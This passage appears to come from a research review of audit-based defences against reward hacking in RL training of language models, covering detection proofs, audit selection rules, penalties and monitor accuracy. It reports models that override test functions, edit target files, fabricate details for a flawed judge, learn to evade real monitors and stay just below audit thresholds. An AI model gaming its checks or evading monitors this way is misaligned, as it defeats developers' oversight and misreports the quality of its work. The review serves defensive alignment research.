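### Why the cheap check cannot reveal hacks

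The reward rose in all of these runs, including those in which correctness collapsed. Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot detect hacks from the training record, which includes every prompt, response, verdict and update, or from anything they compute from it.

The proof compares two versions of the truth. In one, every response that passes is correct. In the other, some are hacks. Both training runs start from the same policy and use the same random numbers, so they begin with the same prompt and the same response. The check returns the same verdict, because its verdict depends on the response and not on which version is true. The algorithm therefore makes the same update, and the second step begins from identical policies again. Step by step, the two runs produce identical records. A monitor that reads only the record will raise an alarm in both cases or in neither, so its detection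 rate equals its false alarm rate. (Everitt and colleagues used a similar pairing of worlds in their proof about corrupted rewards.)

Even if we know that some responses are hacks, we can't tell from the records which ones they are. If we take any version of the truth that contains both hacks and correct responses and swap the two groups, the records again match. A monitor therefore gives each response the same verdict in both versions, and that verdict is right in exactly one of them. So in at least one version, the monitor is wrong at least half of the time.

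Because of the same swap, no update is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses. An update that makes hacks less likely in one version makes correct responses less likely in the other, and developers cannot tell from the record which version they are in. A common safeguard, the penalty for moving too far from the original policy, limits how much the share of hacks can change but does not determine whether it rises or falls. Moya and colleagues also simulated a method that favours policies whose reward is less sensitive to small changes. Depending on its strength, the method sometimes reduced hacks without losing correct responses under one version of the truth, and sometimes under the swapped version, but never under both at once.

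These proofs rule out guarantees that hold for every possible truth, but developers usually know enough about a task to rule out some of these possibilities. For example, a monitor can flag a response that overwrites the test file, because developers know that an honest solution has no reason to do so. Such knowledge helps less with a subtle error in a long program. More verdicts from the same check don't help at all, because both versions of the truth would produce the same verdicts.

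One audit is enough to distinguish the two swapped versions. If it shows that a response is a hack, developers can rule out every version of the truth in which that response is correct.

### Turning audits into a correction

Let *g* be the direction in parameter space that raises acceptance fastest, and *h* the direction that raises the probability of hacks fastest. Ordinary training follows *g*. When audits are always right, fining the hacks they find changes the average update to

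g − λh, with λ = p(1 + F)

The quantity that determined deterrence in Becker's model is thus the strength of the policy update's push away from hacks. Li and colleagues prove more generally that, for GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the expected update depends on an audit rule only through each attempt's chance of an audit and the size of the reward correction.

Pushing against *h* can also make correct responses less likely, because both kinds of response depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of *h* that lies along *g*:

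h⊥ = h − (g·h/|g|²)·g

They call the result projected audit correction. Because *h*⊥ is perpendicular to *g*, subtracting λ*h*⊥ does not change the growth of acceptance for a small step. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so any reduction in hacks must then come with an equal gain in correct responses.

For a policy with two parameters, take *g* = (3, 0) and *h* = (1, 1), which makes *h*⊥ = (0, 1). With λ = 4, which corresponds to auditing 10% of passes with a fine of 39, a small step has these relative effects:

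| Update | Hacks | Correct responses | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | +3 | +6 | +9 |
| Correction without projection | −5 | +2 | −3 |
| Projected correction | −1 | +10 | +9 |

The correction without projection removes more hacks, but it also slows the growth of correct responses. If developers used inverse-propensity weighting instead of the large fine, λ would be 1 and the unprojected update would still increase hacks by 1. Becker's agent would have no reason to prefer a hack under that rule, but in training, hacks can keep growing for a while because they share parameters with the correct responses that the update strengthens.

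Moya and colleagues prove that with projection, hacks decline and correct responses increase whenever

λ|h⊥|² > g·h

The left side is the strength of the correction, and the right side is the speed at which ordinary training would increase hacks. They also bound the hacked share over a whole period of training:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt)·q(0) + (D/4λκ)·(1 − e^(−λκt))

In this formula, *t* is training time, *D* is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacks, and *κ* measures how effective the correction is. If *D* is 0.4 and λ*κ* is 1, the initial hacked share fades, but continuing pressure may keep the share as high as 10%. Doubling λ would halve that maximum.

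The guarantee requires exact labels, an audit set that covers every hack the policy produces, and a correction that stays strong enough as the policy changes. It is exact only for smooth updates without sampling noise. If the check sometimes rejects correct work, preserving acceptance no longer ensures that total correctness rises.

Random audits can relax the coverage requirement. If every accepted response has a known chance of being audited, inverse-propensity weighting gives an estimate of *h* that is correct on average. But at an audit rate of 1%, each hack that developers find is weighted 100 times, and a single batch may push the policy in the wrong direction. In simulations where audits covered only a small, fixed set of responses, hacks remained common.

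Selecting audits at random does not correct inaccurate labels. If auditors never recognise a certain kind of hack, the correction counts it as correct work. Projection then preserves acceptance, but some of the accepted responses may be these hacks, so developers can be sure only of getting more responses that their auditors would approve.

### A test on a language model

Moya and colleagues tried the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave a six-digit sequence of 1s and 2s and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. If the rule turned 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, for example, 122112 would become 122121121221. The simple check covered only the last two digits of the answer. The prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and at least one error before them, so a model that copied the hint passed the check without solving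 the task.

The researchers first trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and wrong answers, so it knew how to hack from the start. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses in each. When they used audits, they audited each accepted response independently at a fixed rate. The results on test prompts, averaged over five runs for each trained version, were as follows:

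| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all passes audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Without audits, training almost eliminated correct answers while the reward approached its maximum. Auditing a quarter of the passes took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293 and kept nearly all of the benefit. The slightly worse result from auditing 50% of the passes is within the variation between runs.

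Projection mattered less than one might expect from the theory. When every pass was audited, the correction without projection ended at 98.4% correct, about the same as with projection. The projected version improved faster. After five rounds, it had reached 85% on a separate set of prompts, compared with 66% for the unprojected version, whose acceptance had fallen below its starting level in four of the five runs.

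The task was favourable to audits because the labels were exact, there was one obvious hack, and the model had already learned to solve the task honestly. The correction therefore only had to shift the model from one familiar behaviour to another. The researchers also made each correction at least as large as the ordinary training step, however few hacks the audits had found. Auditing a quarter of passes worked under these conditions, but it might not be enough with an ordinary fine, which has no such minimum effect.

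## Training experiments on where to spend a limited number of audits

Moya and colleagues picked the passes to audit at random. However, GRPO can reinforce two identical hacks by very different amounts, because each hack's advantage depends on the results of the other attempts at its prompt. Li and colleagues therefore asked which passes developers should audit when they can audit only about a third of them, and what reward an exposed hack should get. Hacking almost disappeared from their training runs with one combination of selection rule and reward, but spread to about half of all attempts with others at the same audit rate.

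### Two tasks and their hacks

For programming problems from LeetCode, Li and colleagues used the training environment from Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). The model can cheat in this environment by defining its own run_tests function, which the grader runs instead of the real tests. An audit runs the real tests. The model earns a reward of 3.5 for a pass, 0.5 for code that compiles but fails, and 0 for a malformed response.

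The other task comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can rewrite both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the test result alone, two learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated only by changing the target to a value it could reach. Li and colleagues used this model, with rewards of 1.2 for a pass, 0.2 for a well-formed failure and 0 for a malformed response. An audit compares the model's expression with the original numbers and target.

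On LeetCode, they trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. On Countdown-Code, each step had 8 attempts at each of 32 problems. The audited runs started from models already trained without audits to the point where about a quarter of attempts were hacks. They then ran for 40 steps, auditing 33% of passes on LeetCode and 28% on Countdown-Code. "Late hacking" below means the share of hacks among all attempts in the last ten steps.

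### What an exposed hack should earn

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at a LeetCode problem are hacks and the other 12 are ordinary failures. The group's average reward is (4 × 3.5 + 12 × 0.5)/16 = 1.25, so each hack has an advantage of +2.25. If developers audit all four passes, the result depends on the reward that they put in place of the 3.5:

| Treatment of the four hacks | Reward for a hack | Advantage of a hack | Advantage of a failure |
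|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 3.5 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Take the reward away | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflected penalty | −2.5 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Taking away a hack's reward gives it the same score as any other failure. All 16 attempts in the group then have the same reward, so the group no longer affects training. The audit removes that group's push towards hacking but doesn't create a push against it, and hacks in unaudited groups are still reinforced.

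Li and colleagues' reflected penalty places a hack as far below a failure as a pass is above it. If a pass earns *a* and a failure earns *b*, an exposed hack earns

2b − a

This is −2.5 on LeetCode and −0.8 on Countdown-Code. The reward at stake on LeetCode is 3, so the penalty amounts to a fine of *F* = 1. The penalty exactly reverses every advantage in a group whose passes are all hacks.

The training runs divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, which changes the hacks' advantage from +2.25 to +1.68 before the audit and from −2.25 to −1.68 after it. With this division, any penalty that puts the hacks below the failures has the same effect on such a group, so a much lighter penalty might also be enough. Hacking still disappeared in a single LeetCode run that used a penalty of −0.25 instead of −2.5.

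Reversing the reward reduces hacking more than cancelling it does, even when developers audit everything. In three LeetCode runs with every pass audited but the reward only cancelled, late hacking was 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4%. With the reflected penalty, it was zero in all three. An audit counts a response as correct if it solves the problem, even if it also defines its own tests. Such responses still earn the full reward, so training keeps reinforcing the habit. In the run with 21.1% late hacking, 43% of responses still defined their own tests.

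### Why a hack gains most when few attempts pass

If *k* of the *K* attempts in a group pass and the others all fail in the same way, each pass has an advantage, after division by the standard deviation, of

√[(K − 1)(K − k)/(K·k)]

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Passes in the group | Advantage of each pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 |

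A hack that is the only pass in its group stands far above the average, while one among 16 passes gains nothing.

Suppose developers can run only 12 audits, and every pass is a hack. They could audit one group with 12 passes or three groups with 4 passes each. Under the reflected penalty, an audit changes a hack's advantage from +0.56 to −0.56 in the group with 12 passes and from +1.68 to −1.68 in the groups with 4. The 12 audits therefore change the hacks' total advantage three times as much when developers use them on the groups with fewer passes.

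Li and colleagues turned this into a rule called low-pass budgeted auditing. After each step, the training program audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has used up the step's audits. If three audits remain and the next group has six passes, the program audits that group with probability one half. This keeps the average number of audits within the budget.

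They proved that the rule minimises what they call the hack mass, which is the sum of the hacks' advantages after the audits, divided by the group size. The proof covers rules that audit whole groups, depend only on the number of passes and give every exposed hack the same reward. It also assumes that an audit is worth no more in a group with many passes than in one with few. The rule was the best of its kind in 123 of 144 comparisons on attempts from real models, and very close to the best in the others.

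### Results at an audit rate of about a third

Every audited run in this table used the reflected penalty on LeetCode and had an audit budget of 33% of passes. Li and colleagues ran each audit rule three times.

| Passes audited | Late hacking | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53.4% | 0 |
| Single passes at random | 45.6–55.8% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups at random | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
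| Groups with fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

Low-pass auditing removed hacking within about ten steps. It also used about half as many audits, because the budget was a share of the passes and fewer attempts passed once the hacking stopped. On problems outside the training set, models from the random-group runs hacked in 49–62% of attempts, compared with at most 0.3% after low-pass auditing. True success rates were about the same under both rules.

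Becker's theory helps explain why random audits failed. When a model's code may be wrong, defining its own tests works as insurance. The tests make no difference if the code is right. If it is wrong, and a third of responses are audited, the response earns an average reward of 2/3 × 3.5 − 1/3 × 2.5 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. Because the alternative to the hack is then certain failure, *s* is zero in the deterrence formula, and a fine of 1 deters the hack only if the audit rate is at least 50%. By the end of the random-group runs, 84–95% of responses defined their own tests.

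Low-pass auditing had the same overall rate but caught every hack in the groups it covered, where hacks would have gained most. During the first five steps, 55–63% of the passes it audited were hacks, compared with 44–46% when the program chose groups at random.

The pattern was similar on Countdown-Code, where the late hacking rate was 50.1% in a single run with random-group audits and 0.08% with low-pass auditing. Here the model trained with low-pass auditing also scored 5.3 percentage points higher on new problems. An even more selective rule matched these results with 648 audits instead of 1,403, but it used the true verdicts to choose groups, and developers would not have those before auditing.

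Targeting audits reduced hacking only when combined with the penalty. When Li and colleagues audited the eight LeetCode groups with the fewest passes at each step and only took the reward away, the hacking rate late in training was 46.4%, no better than the 42.5% from auditing eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, the same targeting reduced it to 0.04%.

The failed runs also show a weakness of low-pass auditing, which mostly ignores groups with at least 12 passes. As hacking spread, the share of hacks in those groups rose from about half to more than 80%. The reflected penalty avoided this problem by removing hacks before they became that common. A developer who starts later may have less success. In one LeetCode run that began at step 120 of training instead of step 80, low-pass auditing with the reflected penalty and a 20% budget still left 31% late hacking.

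### How few audits are enough

In runs starting from step 80, a 20% budget was enough to keep late hacking to 0.12% in one run and 0.27% in another. With a 10% budget, late hacking was 40.2% and 45.0%, because the program corrected too few groups to outweigh the reinforcement of hacks in the rest. The smaller budget hardly reduced the number of audits. One of the 10% runs used 801 over its 40 steps, while the 20% runs used roughly 800 to 870 because hacks no longer added to the number of passes.

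A budget of 10% can work if each audit has more influence. Li and colleagues multiplied the change that an audit made to a group's advantages by 3.1, and late hacking fell to 0.04% in a single run with only 456 audits. The program applied the multiplier after dividing by the standard deviation, whereas that division would have cancelled most of the effect of raising the fine.

An experiment with a penalty of −11.5, or a fine of 4, shows the cancellation. The program audited 40% of LeetCode passes at random, so hacking should have been clearly unprofitable under the deterrence formula, even as insurance. Yet hacking persisted in both runs that audited whole groups. In audited groups whose passes were all hacks, the fine of 4 only reversed the advantages, as a fine of 1 would have. Training still favours the hack because 40% of groups are reversed and 60% are left unchanged.

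Auditing single passes did better than auditing whole groups at the same rate, with hacking almost gone in one run and at 13.7% in the other. If a group of 16 contains four hacks and an audit exposes one, the large penalty raises the standard deviation, which reduces the advantage of the other three from 1.68 to 0.95. Training therefore reinforces the unaudited hacks less. With no penalty beyond a reward of 0, whole-group audits did slightly better on average, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

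Developers can test an audit plan before they commit to it. Li and colleagues had the starting model attempt about 1,000 prompts and calculated the hack mass that each plan would leave. They predicted that hacking would fall below 2% if the hack mass was negative and stay at 10% or more if it was positive. The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs. They had recorded their predictions for 16 of the 39 runs before training, and 13 of those were right. In the other three, hacking ended between 2% and 10%.

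The sign of the hack mass was more informative than its size. A more complex rule, which could audit part of a group, reduced the hack mass further than low-pass auditing did, but training with it produced more late hacking (48% against 31% in the comparison that began at step 120). Li and colleagues have not checked whether a simpler measurement would have predicted the outcomes as well.

### Corrections that are right on average

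Developers can use random audits to reproduce, on average, the result of auditing everything, which low-pass auditing doesn't allow. They do this with inverse-propensity weighting, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced for surveys in 1952.

Suppose a false pass has a reward of *a*, a full audit would change it to *c*, and the program audits it with probability *p*. The full correction is *c* − *a*. Dividing it by *p* gives an exposed hack a reward of

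a + (c − a)/p

An unaudited hack keeps *a*. The average of the two cases is

(1 − p)·a + p·[a + (c − a)/p] = a + (c − a) = c

On Countdown-Code, with *a* = 1.2, *c* = −0.8 and *p* = 0.28, an exposed hack gets −5.94.

Passes don't all need the same probability of being audited. Suppose half of 100 passes on hard problems are false, and a tenth of 100 passes on easy problems are. Auditors who check 40 of the hard ones and 10 of the easy ones will find about 21 false passes among 50, or 42%, although the true share is 30%. Weighting each false pass they find by one over its probability of being audited gives 20 × 2.5 + 1 × 10 = 60 false passes among 200, which matches the true share. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that a correction designed for equal probabilities can be too large or too small when the probabilities differ.

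*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which such an estimate is exactly right on average. Every episode must have some chance of an audit, the probabilities must be known and fixed before auditing starts, and the draws must be independent. The estimate is then right on average even if the predictions that fill in for the missing audits are wrong. Low-pass auditing gives some episodes no chance of an audit, so its catches cannot give an unbiased estimate of how common hacking is.

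Being right on average has a cost in noise. The variance of the corrected reward is

(c − a)²·(1 − p)/p

For Countdown-Code, this means a standard deviation of 3.2 at an audit rate of 28%, 6 at 10% and 20 at 1%, compared with a gap of only 2 between a pass and an exposed hack.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also means the average is no longer correct. For example, if an audit exposes one hack in a Countdown group with four hacks and four failures, that hack's reward of −5.94 becomes an advantage of −2.42, and the three unaudited hacks get +0.59 each. Averaged over all possible draws, the hack mass is +0.02, so training still favors hacking very slightly. A full audit would make it −0.47. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on dividing computing effort among attempts, likewise describes its reweighting as exact only before practical steps such as this division.

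The runs confirmed this. Late hacking was 19% in a run that combined inverse-propensity weighting with the division. In three runs that used the weighting without the division, it stayed below 1%, but the models' solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than after low-pass auditing. Some of their answers reached the length limit, but low-pass auditing still led by 4.5 to 5.9 points among answers that the program could read.

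Nazmus Sakib, Sadif Ahmed and Nafiu Rahman had described a way around the division in a blog post of October 2026, *Audit the group, not the patch*. According to Li and colleagues, their method corrects advantages instead of rewards. The program calculates a group's advantages with and without a full audit, and divides the difference by the probability *q* that it audits the group:

corrected advantage = A_unaudited + (A_audited − A_unaudited)/q

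In the LeetCode group with four hacks, these advantages are +1.68 and −1.68. If the program audits a third of the groups, the hacks' advantage is 1.68 − 3 × 3.35 = −8.4 when it audits this group and +1.68 when it does not. The average is −1.68, the same as under a full audit.

With this method, late hacking on LeetCode was 0.1%, 3.4% and 0.2% in three runs at the usual budget. It was 0.8% in a run with a 10% budget, at which ordinary low-pass auditing failed. The method also nearly eliminated hacking on Countdown-Code, but the share of new problems the models solved was 8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after low-pass auditing.

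### Why the right average can train worse

To test whether the loss arose because a full audit is itself a poor target, Li and colleagues audited every pass on Countdown-Code. The resulting models came within about two points of those from low-pass auditing, which used 28% as many audits. The loss therefore came from how the program chose its audits and from the noise in the corrections.

Errors in the corrections don't simply average out during training, because a bad update changes the policy that makes the next attempts, and later corrections apply to those attempts instead. Most training programs also limit the size of an update. Suppose three updates push towards hacking by +1, +1 and −8, for a correct average of −2. If the program limits each push to a size of 1, the average becomes +1/3. Hacking did fall in the Countdown runs, so this can't be the whole explanation there, and Li and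 colleagues have not identified which part of the randomness caused the damage.

Their low-pass rule has the opposite trade-off. It never corrects some groups, so its average update differs from that of a full audit, but what it does correct depends little on chance. They also combined the two approaches by giving every group with a pass at least a 10% chance of an audit, and groups with fewer passes a higher chance. In a single run, final accuracy was 6.8 points higher than with equal probabilities and 1.2 points lower than with low-pass auditing.

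Moya and colleagues' projected audit correction performed badly in the same environment. The original version ruined the model within one step, and in a run with an adapted version, hacking rose to 65% late in training. Li and colleagues point out that this method leaves the false rewards in place, so the ordinary part of each update keeps reinforcing hacks.

Sakib and colleagues gave the opposite advice, to favour groups with more passes, because they aimed to estimate the training signal precisely. They worked with a fixed collection of attempts at software tasks and trained no model. A group with ten passes contains ten verdicts that an audit might overturn, so leaving it out can add more error to an estimate than leaving out a group with one pass.

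Neyman allocation is the statistical principle of sampling more where results vary more. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies it to choosing where a model should begin its practice attempts. The method samples a starting point in proportion to how often the policy reaches it and how much the results from there vary.

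However, reducing variance doesn't always mean auditing groups with many passes more often. When Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce the variance of their own Countdown corrections, the probabilities were higher for groups with fewer passes. A developer who wants a precise estimate should calculate the variance for the task and correction being used, rather than assume that either order is best.

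### When the audit is slow or has a blind spot

In both environments, the audit was a quick computation that Li and colleagues treated as always right. Khalifa and colleagues had designed Countdown-Code so that the truth would be exact and quick to compute. Low-pass auditing on LeetCode used about 35 audits per step, and the program needed the verdicts before it could update the model. Getting that many verdicts at every step would be hard if each audit took an expert several hours.

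An auditor that catches only some hacks can reinforce the ones it misses. Suppose it recognises two of the four hacks in the LeetCode group and gives each a reward of −2.5. The group's average reward falls from 1.25 to 0.5, which raises the advantage of the two missed hacks from +2.25 to +3. If those two used a subtler trick, training favours that trick more than it would have without an audit. Wong and colleagues found in the LeetCode environment that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting the monitors' systematic flaws. Monitors that gave models more information through their rewards suppressed hacking better, but models also evaded them more often.

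Li and colleagues have not tested larger models or training beyond a few dozen steps. One of their runs suggests that 40 steps can be too few to judge by. That run combined low-pass auditing at 10% with a penalty of −11.5. Hacking fell to 2% about halfway through but was back at 10% by the end. When they continued training, hacking reached 45% within ten steps.

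## Training experiments on how frequent, severe and accurate audits should be

In Becker's theory, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 deters as much as a 20% chance of a fine of 5. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues trained a policy under each penalty scheme and got better results from the frequent, mild audits. Other researchers have trained policies against inaccurate checks, some with random errors and some with errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

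### A judge with blind spots

Because developers can't run tests on the answer to an everyday question, they often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. Wang and colleagues used a small reward model, the proxy, to score every response during training. They averaged the scores of two larger reward models into a "gold" score, which stood in for true quality. In the audit experiments, the proxy and the policy both started from the same model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the proxy agreed with the gold score on about 80% of pairs of responses.

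The policy could not alter either score, so the experiment tests hacking of a judge's blind spots rather than tampering with measurements. This proxy cannot check facts, for example, and it scores confident details above an admission of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues asked their models about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against this proxy invented details in 97% of cases, compared with 83% before reinforcement learning.

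The researchers put both scores on a common scale and called the amount by which the proxy score exceeded the gold score "rent", an economist's term for income a firm gets without producing anything of value. Without audits, rent made up 41% of the increase in the proxy score during training.

An audit replaced the proxy score *z_p* with the gold score *z_g* and fined any rent above a tolerance *τ*:

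R = z_g − F·max(0, z_p − z_g − τ)

The tolerance was high enough that 90% of the starting policy's responses incurred no fine. Above the tolerance, the fine grew with the rent, so a slightly overrated response was fined less than a grossly overrated one.

Wang and colleagues kept *p*·*F* at 1 while they varied the audit rate. Suppose a response has a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of 0.5, and the tolerance is 1. Its rent is 1.5, of which 0.5 is subject to the fine:

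| Audit rate *p* | Fine *F* | Reward if audited | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | −24.5 | 1.47 |
| 5% | 20 | −9.5 | 1.43 |
| 20% | 5 | −2 | 1.20 |

The average fine is 0.5 in every row, but the average reward falls as audits become more frequent, because each audit also removes the 1.5 of excess reward that the proxy gave.

### Frequent mild audits against rare severe ones

Each run lasted 600 steps of 512 responses, which meant about 10 audits per step at the lowest rate and 102 at the highest. The gold score was now part of the reward, so it could no longer serve as a neutral measure of the result. Wang and colleagues instead had two language models from another family compare the final policy's responses with the starting policy's on 300 prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons that went to the final policy. The averages below come from three runs each, except for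 the last row, which comes from two:

| Audits | Share of responses audited | Fine *F* | Win rate | Rent as a share of the gain in proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0.666 | 41% |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 37% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 20% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 21% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 11% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 5% |
| Every response | 100% | – | 0.757 | −26% |

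(The negative share in the last row means that the gold score rose more than the proxy score.)

At a constant *p*·*F*, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.065). Rare, severe audits produced a win rate of 0.672, barely higher than with no audits. Nearly all of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Raising it from 5% to 20% added only 0.005, so 0.039 is a poor guide to what a developer would gain by auditing more than 5% of responses.

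The rare audits halved the share of rent but did little to produce responses that the judges preferred. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this weak result to extreme updates. Their algorithm compares each response with others to the same prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a large fine enters the update at full size. The most negative advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 at an audit rate of 20%, and −28.7 at 2%, where a few fined responses dominated each update.

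Dividing by the standard deviation would limit these extremes but would also cancel much of the fine, as it did when Li and colleagues raised their penalty to −11.5. Rare, severe audits are therefore at a disadvantage under both kinds of algorithm, because the fine is too disruptive without the division and too weak with it.

Frequent audits might also help by giving the policy more accurate scores. To test this, Wang and colleagues audited 5% of responses without a fine. The win rate rose by 0.014, compared with 0.043 at the same audit rate with a fine of 20, and they concluded that deterrence probably accounted for most of the gain. That conclusion is reasonable for a 5% audit rate, but they did not run the same test at 20%. Four times as many responses received accurate scores at that rate, so a larger part of the gain could have come from the scores themselves.

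### Random and targeted audits

For targeted audits, Wang and colleagues added a second proxy from a different model family. They audited a response when the main proxy's score exceeded the second's by more than a fixed threshold, reasoning that a large gap suggests an overrated response. The threshold would have selected 5% of the starting policy's responses. As training changed the policy, the proxies disagreed more often, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. This made targeted audits more expensive, while the cost of random audits stayed constant.

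Random audits at a rate of 5% raised the win rate by 0.0028 per thousand audits, and targeted audits raised it by 0.0026. The researchers concluded that random audits are as efficient as targeted ones, but this comparison favours whichever method used fewer audits, because later audits add less than early ones. Random audits at a rate of 20% raised the win rate by only about 0.0008 per thousand, and the targeted audits beat them with fewer than half as many audits. The targeted runs also ended 0.023 above the random runs at 5%, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.053. Targeting may therefore have a modest advantage, but the experiment was too small to establish one.

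With a fixed threshold, the policy could also avoid audits by staying just below it. Economists have found that taxpayers' incomes cluster just below the point where a higher tax rate begins, a pattern called bunching. Wang and colleagues looked for bunching in the disagreement between the two proxies. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores outside a narrow window below the audit threshold and compared it with the number of responses inside the window. Under targeted audits, the window held 3.7% more responses than the curve predicted. Under random audits, which have no threshold, it held 0.1% more. The interval for the difference of 3.6 percentage points runs from −0.2 to 7.6 and includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the policy learned to stay just below the threshold. The audit rate also rose, which shows that the policy did not evade the targeted audits on a large scale.

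Targeting made far more difference in Li and colleagues' coding runs, where it reduced hacking from about half of all attempts to almost none. One reason may be that Li and colleagues audited the groups in which their algorithm would reinforce an unchecked hack most strongly, while Wang and colleagues looked for responses that were likely to be overrated. Wang and colleagues' algorithm also magnifies lone successes less.

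The experiments also targeted different behaviours. A response either defines its own test function or it doesn't, and each success makes the next attempt more likely. A somewhat better audit rule can therefore determine whether the habit spreads or dies out. Rent varies by degree, so removing a little more of it makes responses a little better. There was also less to gain in the experiment with reward models, where auditing every response raised the win rate by only 0.091 and targeted audits raised it by 0.065. Neither team tried its rule on the other's task, so these explanations remain untested.

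### When the check errs at random

In both sets of experiments, the researchers treated the audit as always right. Most studies of errors in checking concern the routine check that supplies the reward, but an unreliable audit also feeds false information into the same training update.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theory of training with checks whose mistakes depend only on whether a response is correct. The outcome of training depends on *J*, which is 1 minus the share of wrong responses the check accepts, minus the share of correct responses it rejects. A check that accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones has a *J* of 0.7. If *J* is positive, training still moves towards correct responses, but more slowly. If it is zero, the check carries no information, and if it is negative, training favours wrong responses. The same factor appears in Polinsky and Shavell's model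 of mistaken verdicts, where it measures how much deterrence remains.

A slower run can still end with a worse model, because training has to stop eventually. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of mistaken checks, including experiments on this theory. In code training with a *J* of 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most mistakes were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 under a clean check.

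Training can tolerate many grading mistakes if they affect all attempts at a problem together. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. With a fixed probability, they reversed every test result for a group of attempts, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. Final scores stayed within one percentage point of the clean runs when the researchers reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Performance fell substantially at 40% and above.

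The algorithm's comparison within a group explains this tolerance. Reversing a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage *A* in it, so the average advantage is

(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

At a 20% error rate, training keeps 60% of its push in the right direction. Mistakes that affect single attempts did more damage than mistakes that affect whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual attempts with a probability of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups at the same rate and 0.900 without mistakes. This comparison rests on only two runs with single-attempt mistakes. The algorithm reinforces a lone false pass especially strongly. A mistaken audit resembles the single-attempt case, especially when the fine is large.

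### When a policy can learn the mistakes

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* uses training runs to compare random mistakes with those of real monitors. Wong and colleagues used the LeetCode environment in which a response can define its own test function. An imperfect monitor checked every attempt for hacking, which amounts to an audit rate of 100%. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, a pass earned another 3, and flagged attempts lost 3.

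The researchers simulated some monitors by randomly reversing enough of the true labels to make the monitor right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The real monitors included a large language model that judged each response and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The researchers trained ten policies under each condition.

Wong and colleagues calculate the average rewards for hacking and honest work under a monitor that is right 90% of the time. A hack earns 3.5 but loses 3 the nine times in ten it is caught, so it averages 0.8. When hacking starts to spread, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and averages about 1.25 after penalties for false alarms. By the same arithmetic, honest work earns more than hacking only while the monitor is right more than about 82% of the time. At 70%, a hack would average 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65.

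Yet the random monitors, at 90% and even at 70% accuracy, suppressed hacks as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training, and the policy learned to solve as many problems or more. Most runs with a real monitor ended in hacking. Real monitors repeat their mistakes, so a policy can learn which hacks they miss. It can't do this when mistakes are random, because no way of writing a hack is then safer than another.

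The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined. The accuracy of three other language models not used in the training also fell by 30% to 34% on the same policies. A second model used to audit the first one's verdicts may therefore miss many of the same hacks. More capable judges withstood training better. All four judges had looked about equally accurate beforehand, but policies trained against the strongest solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the original judge.

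Hacking was also less common on easier problems. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where honest work earns more reward.

### Penalties, filtering and the size of the fine

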